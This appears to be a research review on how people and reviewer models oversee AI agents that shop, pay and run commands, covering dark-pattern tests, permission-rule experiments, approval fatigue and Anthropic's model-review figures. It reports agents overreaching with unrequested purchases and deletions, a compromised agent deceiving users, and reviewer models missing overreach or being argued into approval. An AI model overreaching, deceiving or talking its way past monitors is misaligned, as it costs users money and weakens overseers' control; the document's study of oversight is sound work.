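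The researchers first tested six agents without supervision. Four combined browser-control software with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other two were OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are little evidence of how today's agents would do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each fell for 6 of the 16 designs. Operator fell for none, avoiding 11 and stopping to ask the user in the other 5. Agents sometimes noticed a problem but went ahead anyway, as when Claude 3.7 Sonnet saw the duplicate item in the cart and still checked out.

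Then 22 people each did eight of the tasks alone and oversaw Operator on the other eight. They watched recordings of the agent, and could let the video continue to approve its actions or skip the task to object. The table gives the share who avoided the manipulation on six of the sites:

| Manipulation | People alone | People overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Extra item in the cart | 70.0% | 100.0% |
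| Harmful setting already selected | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Across all 16 designs, the average rate was 72 per cent for people alone and 85 per cent for people overseeing the agent. Overseers did better on ten designs, equally well on four and worse on two. With about 11 people in each group, one person's choice changes a rate by roughly nine percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little.

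Much of this result may be due to Operator rather than the overseers. The overseers' five lowest rates, the last five in the table, came from the five sites where Operator had stopped to ask in the earlier test. On the other 11 sites, it had already avoided the trap, and people mostly had to let it continue. The average therefore reflects the agent's behavior more than how well people decide when it leaves a decision to them.

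#### What narrowed people's attention

Overseers looked mainly at what the agent had selected. Some examined only the chosen product or the one browser tab the agent had opened, and missed manipulation elsewhere on the site. One accepted the agent's choice of bin bags and only realised they might be too small after returning to the site. This narrow focus would make the steered-choice attack on AP2 even harder to notice.

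The screen layout made the problem worse. One half showed the agent's plan in words and the other half showed its actions. Eight people described switching between the two and often missing actions as a result. The display also didn't explain the agent's choices, so 13 people had to guess the reasons. Overseers reported noticing no manipulation in 66 per cent of cases, compared with 59 per cent when they worked alone.

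They still avoided more of the traps, partly because they often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. This caution can protect a user who hasn't identified the problem, but it also interrupts some harmless tasks. Tang and colleagues recommend using the web page itself to mark what the agent has read and considered, so that people don't have to follow two displays.

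Deception by the agent itself may be even harder to detect. In Li, Dai and colleagues' *Are You Sure?* (2026), only 8.6 per cent of 303 participants noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them.

People can also check carefully and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people who oversaw agents ran tests and inspected results but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Similarly, a shopper might check the price, the seller and the delivery date without looking at another shop. The participants were about as confident on tasks where they caught few defects as on tasks where they caught many. Faster checking may not solve this. Hossain and colleagues report that a display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find errors more quickly but also increased their false confidence.

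### The few tests with payments or bank staff

None of these studies put real money at risk, and no published experiment seems to have had people approve an AI agent's real payments. The closest evidence comes from studies of fraud analysts, bank customers and loan officers.

#### Professional fraud analysts

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022), three professional fraud analysts reviewed real card transactions from an online retailer. The transactions were from 2019, so no money depended on the analysts' decisions. The retailer's software had already approved the safest payments and rejected the riskiest, and about 15 per cent of those left for review were fraudulent. An analyst could approve a payment, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

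Seeing the software's risk score hardly helped the analysts find fraud. They caught 48.6 per cent of the frauds using the transaction data alone and 49.3 per cent when they also saw the score. But the score reduced the share of legitimate payments they declined from 18.7 to 12.0 per cent, and cut the average time per payment, including senior review, from 79 to 51 seconds.

The researchers then added explanations of the score, which made the analysts slower without improving their decisions. With one type of explanation, analysts said they were sure of their decision 36 per cent of the time, up from 24 per cent with the score alone. An earlier study with the same analysts had found that explanations improved accuracy, but in that study half of the payments were fraudulent and analysts couldn't refer cases to a colleague. The new study also differed in several other ways, so the mix of payments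 may not explain the whole difference. Still, the contrast is a clear reason not to apply results from an even mix to real payments.

Three analysts are too few to represent a profession, and they saw the displays in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. But the results suggest that professional experience alone doesn't make reviewers reliable.

#### Bank customers

*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) tested the design of a banking app in a much larger experiment. In it, 8,958 UK adults completed three simulated payment tasks: a bill for a new kitchen, a laptop from an online seller, and overdue tax. One payment was a scam, and participants earned rewards for avoiding it and making the other two.

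Among people using an app like those that banks were using, 22 per cent made the fraudulent payment. The best version showed warnings only for risky payments and added prominent buttons to cancel, save the payment for later or call the bank. Among people using that version, 4 per cent made the fraudulent payment, but the share of legitimate payments completed also fell, from 57 to 50 per cent. Without the buttons, risk-based warnings had no significant effect on fraud.

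Agent providers could easily copy this. An approval screen with only "approve" and "refuse" gives a doubtful user no convenient way to wait or ask for help. The effect may be smaller in practice, because participants knew that some of the payments might be fraudulent. Even with the standard app, they failed to complete 43 per cent of legitimate payments, which no real bank could accept.

Two studies of crypto wallets also concern approval screens. In *When Friction Helps* (2026), 109 people played a blockchain version of Connect Four and made better decisions when they had to confirm each move in their wallet than when software authorised moves automatically. However, the players were confirming their own moves, whereas someone approving an agent's purchase is judging software's choice. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) compared two signing screens with 128 experienced wallet users,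 but nobody connected a real wallet or made a transaction.

#### Loan officers and investment advisers

Experiments with bank staff mostly concern credit or advice, and their results are mixed:

- In a field experiment described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to question the AI's recommendations.
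- *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) studied investment advice at a large European savings bank. Giving a banker the final say did not lead to the inefficient overriding of AI advice that some critics had feared.
- EU Policy Lab (2024), a research group at the European Commission, describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with fair or biased AI advice. They were just as likely to follow the biased advice as the fair advice, EU Policy Lab (2025) reports.

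Encouraging reviewers to disagree may be as useful for payments as for loans, but a loan officer has a whole file to study and usually more than 30 seconds to study it.

#### Why there is so little evidence

Real payment errors are too rare for a small live trial. At one fraud in 10,000 payments, a million payments contain only about 100 frauds, and some go undetected. Akesson and colleagues estimate that a live test of their app might need many millions of payments. A researcher could plant fake bad requests instead, but would have to make sure nobody lost money when a participant approved one.

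The shortage of data also affects people who plan fraud teams. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system, needs figures for how long analysts take per case and how often they are right. Its developers found no public source for the time, so they assumed a median of six minutes. They also assumed that analysts stop 55 per cent of the scams they review and wrongly refuse 3 per cent of legitimate payments, a quarter of the rate for the three analysts who saw a risk score. Banks could replace these assumptions with figures from their own records, because they know which flagged payments their analysts released and which of those payments customers later reported as fraud.

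## Experiments on standing rules and repeated prompts

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people who wrote standing rules once, for software to apply, let the agent do more unrequested things than people who approved every action. Standing rules were worth testing because asking people less often might help if they miss bad requests when they judge each one.

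### One day, supervised in three ways

Yan analysed the decisions of 113 US adults who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent as it proposed 18 actions during a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, which Yan calls overreach: calling the airport, deleting an old timesheet, posting publicly about the trip, reading bank transactions, reading private messages, and buying $12 travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass.

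Each participant used one of three designs:

- **Per-action approval:** 34 people allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- **Model review:** a language model let eight actions go ahead and referred ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the 44 people in this group.
- **User-written rules:** 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five routine actions outside these categories ran automatically.

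| | Per-action approval | Model review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested purchases blocked | 66% | 56% | 34–46% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rate for purchases is a range because four people had chosen "allow" or "never" for spending, and the rate depends on how many of them chose "never". The other 31 had chosen "ask" and refused 39 per cent of the purchases.

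After adjusting for differences between the actions, Yan estimates that the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than model review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan initially assigned participants at random but later added some to the rules group alone. Among the 94 randomly assigned participants, the gap between the rules and per-action approval was 25.0 points, so the later additions don't explain that gap.

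The rules reduced the number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9 but saved little time, because writing them took about half a minute. They would probably save more time on later days, when they had already been written.

### Why the rules stopped so little

Most of the rules left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 people faced 245 overreaching actions in total:

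- "Never" rules blocked 31.
- "Allow" rules let 15 through.
- "Ask" rules sent 199 back to the participants, who approved 133 and refused 66.

So 148 unwanted actions ran, and the user had approved 133 of them.

People in the rules group approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40 per cent under per-action approval. Some of this gap arises because people who had chosen "never" for a category received no requests about it. But that can't explain why the rules blocked less overall, because the total includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps people assumed that their rules had already filtered out the bad requests, but Yan's data can't confirm this.

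Participants also changed their minds. In 56 cases, a participant had said before the task that the agent should never take a similar action, but then wrote an "ask" rule. When the agent asked, participants approved 24 of those actions. Even so, people in all three groups reported a high degree of control.

Not every approval was a mistake. Yan counts the insurance as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but some travellers may be glad of the offer. The participants also weren't spending their own money.

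#### Rules that might suit payments better

The spending category was too broad. "Never" would have blocked the airport ride, and "allow" would have let both unrequested purchases through. Broad categories are only part of the explanation. None of the day's tasks required the agent to read private information, but people couldn't have known that when they wrote the rule, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask" for it.

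A price limit alone, like the one in a signed AP2 mandate, wouldn't have solved the problem either, because a limit high enough for the $35 ride would also have allowed the $12 insurance and the $25 lounge pass. A list of approved payees containing only the ride company would probably have stopped both.

Yan suggests that software could learn from a user's repeated decisions and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. The confirmation is important because repeated approvals are poor evidence that the user wants the agent to stop asking. As Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let the Agent Do It?*, people may approve the same thing repeatedly because they are tired or in a hurry.

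Software also has to identify which rule covers an action. Yan built a classifier that does this by reading the descriptions of an agent's tools. In a test on 120 tools, a "never" rule let through 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 per cent of the others. These errors didn't affect the results of the experiment because Yan had classified its actions in advance.

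### Approval fatigue in everyday use

Yan's participants each made at most 18 decisions, probably too few to tire them. Evidence on longer use comes mainly from coding agents, which request user approval before running commands or changing files.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do. These figures don't measure how often review fails, because a user who refuses a bad command has no accident to report.

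Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, said they read nothing. People tend to describe their own habits favourably, so they may review requests less carefully than they reported.

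Usage data are consistent with these findings. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of individual requests.

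However, a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI uses a model to review its coding agent's requests to act outside a restricted environment. Although the model doesn't get tired, it approved 99.1 per cent of these requests in the company's internal use.

An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. The company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, in each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

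That decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although testers who reached 50 requests before the dangerous one may have been hastier from the start. Fatigue can't be the main problem, though, because about five in six testers missed the command even early on. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, but they worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers might be more careful with their own projects.

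### Model review compared with human review

Anthropic gave the same 1,053 commands to the model that reviews actions in Claude Code, which blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The model stopped 800 commands that people had approved and allowed 6 that people had stopped. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, so adding human review would have raised the share stopped by less than one percentage point. Anthropic was promoting automatic review when it published these figures, so an independent replication would be valuable.

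An earlier test was less favourable to the model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions. The model missed 17 per cent of them and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A payment reviewer could make the same mistake with a vague instruction such as "replace my luggage when there is a sale".

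If 10 of 10,000 payment requests were bad, these rates would mean stopping about 8 bad payments and blocking 40 good ones. At the rates for the ordinary prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people would stop 4 or 5 bad payments and refuse 833 good ones. Neither set of rates comes from payments, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

Anthropic warned in the earlier article that the model is no substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high. Its later experiment suggests that such review is uncommon.

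In Yan's study, the model correctly identified all seven overreaching actions as needing a decision, but people then approved 46 per cent of them. If the model had refused every action it referred to people, it would have blocked all the overreach but also three necessary actions, including the airport ride. A wallet could instead refuse extras that no instruction covers and ask the user about purchases that the task might require. Users who wanted the insurance could still order it themselves.

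*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often make users choose between frequent permission requests and a reviewer model whose decisions they can barely influence.

### What may carry over to payments

Habit and time pressure probably affect payment approvals too, because neither depends on what the request is about. But a developer can receive hundreds of requests in a day, while a shopper whose agent buys a few things a week is unlikely to get tired. An employee who approves an agent's invoice payments all day is more like the developer in this respect.

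Payment requests are also easier to understand than computer commands, even if they omit details such as the date of a flight. Shoppers are spending their own money, which should make them more careful than paid testers. But a settled stablecoin payment is hard to recover, whereas developers can often restore a file from a backup. A model that is good at spotting dangerous commands may still be poor at noticing that a suitcase is overpriced.

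### Remedies for weak supervision

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue for many remedies drawn from research on automation, including the four below, but don't test them. Other evidence is also limited, because research on overseeing AI is mostly conceptual or based on artificial tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

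#### Asking only about large or irreversible payments

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a coding agent that goes ahead with low-risk actions and stops for review before higher-risk ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that refers 500 actions a day to a reviewer who tires can produce worse results than one that refers five. Its results come from a model of the reviewer, not from experiments with people.

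Some support comes from real users. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77 per cent said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes but only 3 per cent of individual requests. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher figure doesn't show that they catch more errors.

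In Yan's study, model review cut the number of requests from 18 to 10, but people didn't block more overreach. Asking less often may therefore help mainly those who would otherwise receive dozens of requests.

A payment threshold also needs a limit on the running total. Suppose an agent makes 40 payments a month, 36 of them below $50. If the wallet requests approval only for payments of $50 or more, the user gets 4 requests instead of 40, but almost $1,800 could go out without approval. A $300 monthly limit on unapproved payments would cap that loss.

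The amount alone also doesn't show how risky a purchase is. A $400 suitcase that the shop will take back may be a safer purchase than a non-refundable £180 ticket. Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests show whether the user can undo an action, and that irreversible actions get stronger warnings or an extra confirmation. A wallet could do this if shops supplied their refund terms in a machine-readable form.

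Making more actions reversible is another way to ask less often. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer interactions with the user and matched the usual success rate of 99 per cent. A shopping agent could similarly collect orders that aren't urgent and present them together in the evening. Some prices would change in the meantime, and the file system's results don't show how well people check a whole batch at the end. Yan suggests giving users a short countdown in which to cancel reversible actions.

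#### Planted test errors

A firm can plant known errors among real requests and count how many its reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues propose giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. Anthropic's experiment shows that such tests are feasible and can be safe, because nothing ran when someone approved the dangerous command. A company could test its accounts staff with a fake invoice that would not be paid even if they approved it.

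Planted errors are less certain to improve detection, since the medical experiments described earlier had mixed results. Measuring one reviewer's detection rate also takes time. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. A reviewer who handles 50 requests a day, with one planted error per 100 requests, would take 40 working days to see those 20 errors. A firm can measure the rate for a whole team much sooner.

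Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well. The method is impractical for shoppers because they make too few purchases and would probably resent fake ones.

#### Rotating reviewers

If reviewers get worse as a session goes on, a firm can replace them or give them a different task before that happens. In Anthropic's figures, the share of dangerous requests that reviewers caught fell from 17 to 5 per cent. Even if fatigue caused the whole decline and a fresh reviewer reversed it completely, rotation would catch only 12 more of every 100 dangerous requests late in a session, and 83 would still get through.

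A drawback of rotation is that a new reviewer doesn't know what the agent did earlier, so the approval screen has to show that history. Someone who supervises their own shopping agent usually has nobody to hand over to, but can at least leave non-urgent requests until the next day.

#### Separating the reviewer from whoever gains

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person who reviews an agent's work shouldn't benefit from approving it. The developer with a three-hour deadline had an obvious reason to approve everything. In a company, an employee who needs supplies urgently could have a colleague review the agent's order. The colleague would need enough time and knowledge to check the order, and shouldn't have a target for the number of approvals.

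None of the experiments above tested this separation with people, and the nearest evidence concerns AI models. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the model that reviews its actions, so that the agent can't argue for approval. The reviewer did worse on the company's test cases when it was also given those explanations and the results from the agent's tools. People might likewise judge a purchase better if they saw the facts before the agent's reasons for it.

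Consumers can't be independent reviewers of their own purchases, but they bear the cost of a bad one, so a conflict of interest is more likely to lie with the company that designs the approval screen. A shopping app that earns money from each sale has a reason to make approval easy and refusal awkward. A bank that has to refund some wrong payments has less reason to do this, which is an argument for asking users to approve purchases in their bank's app.
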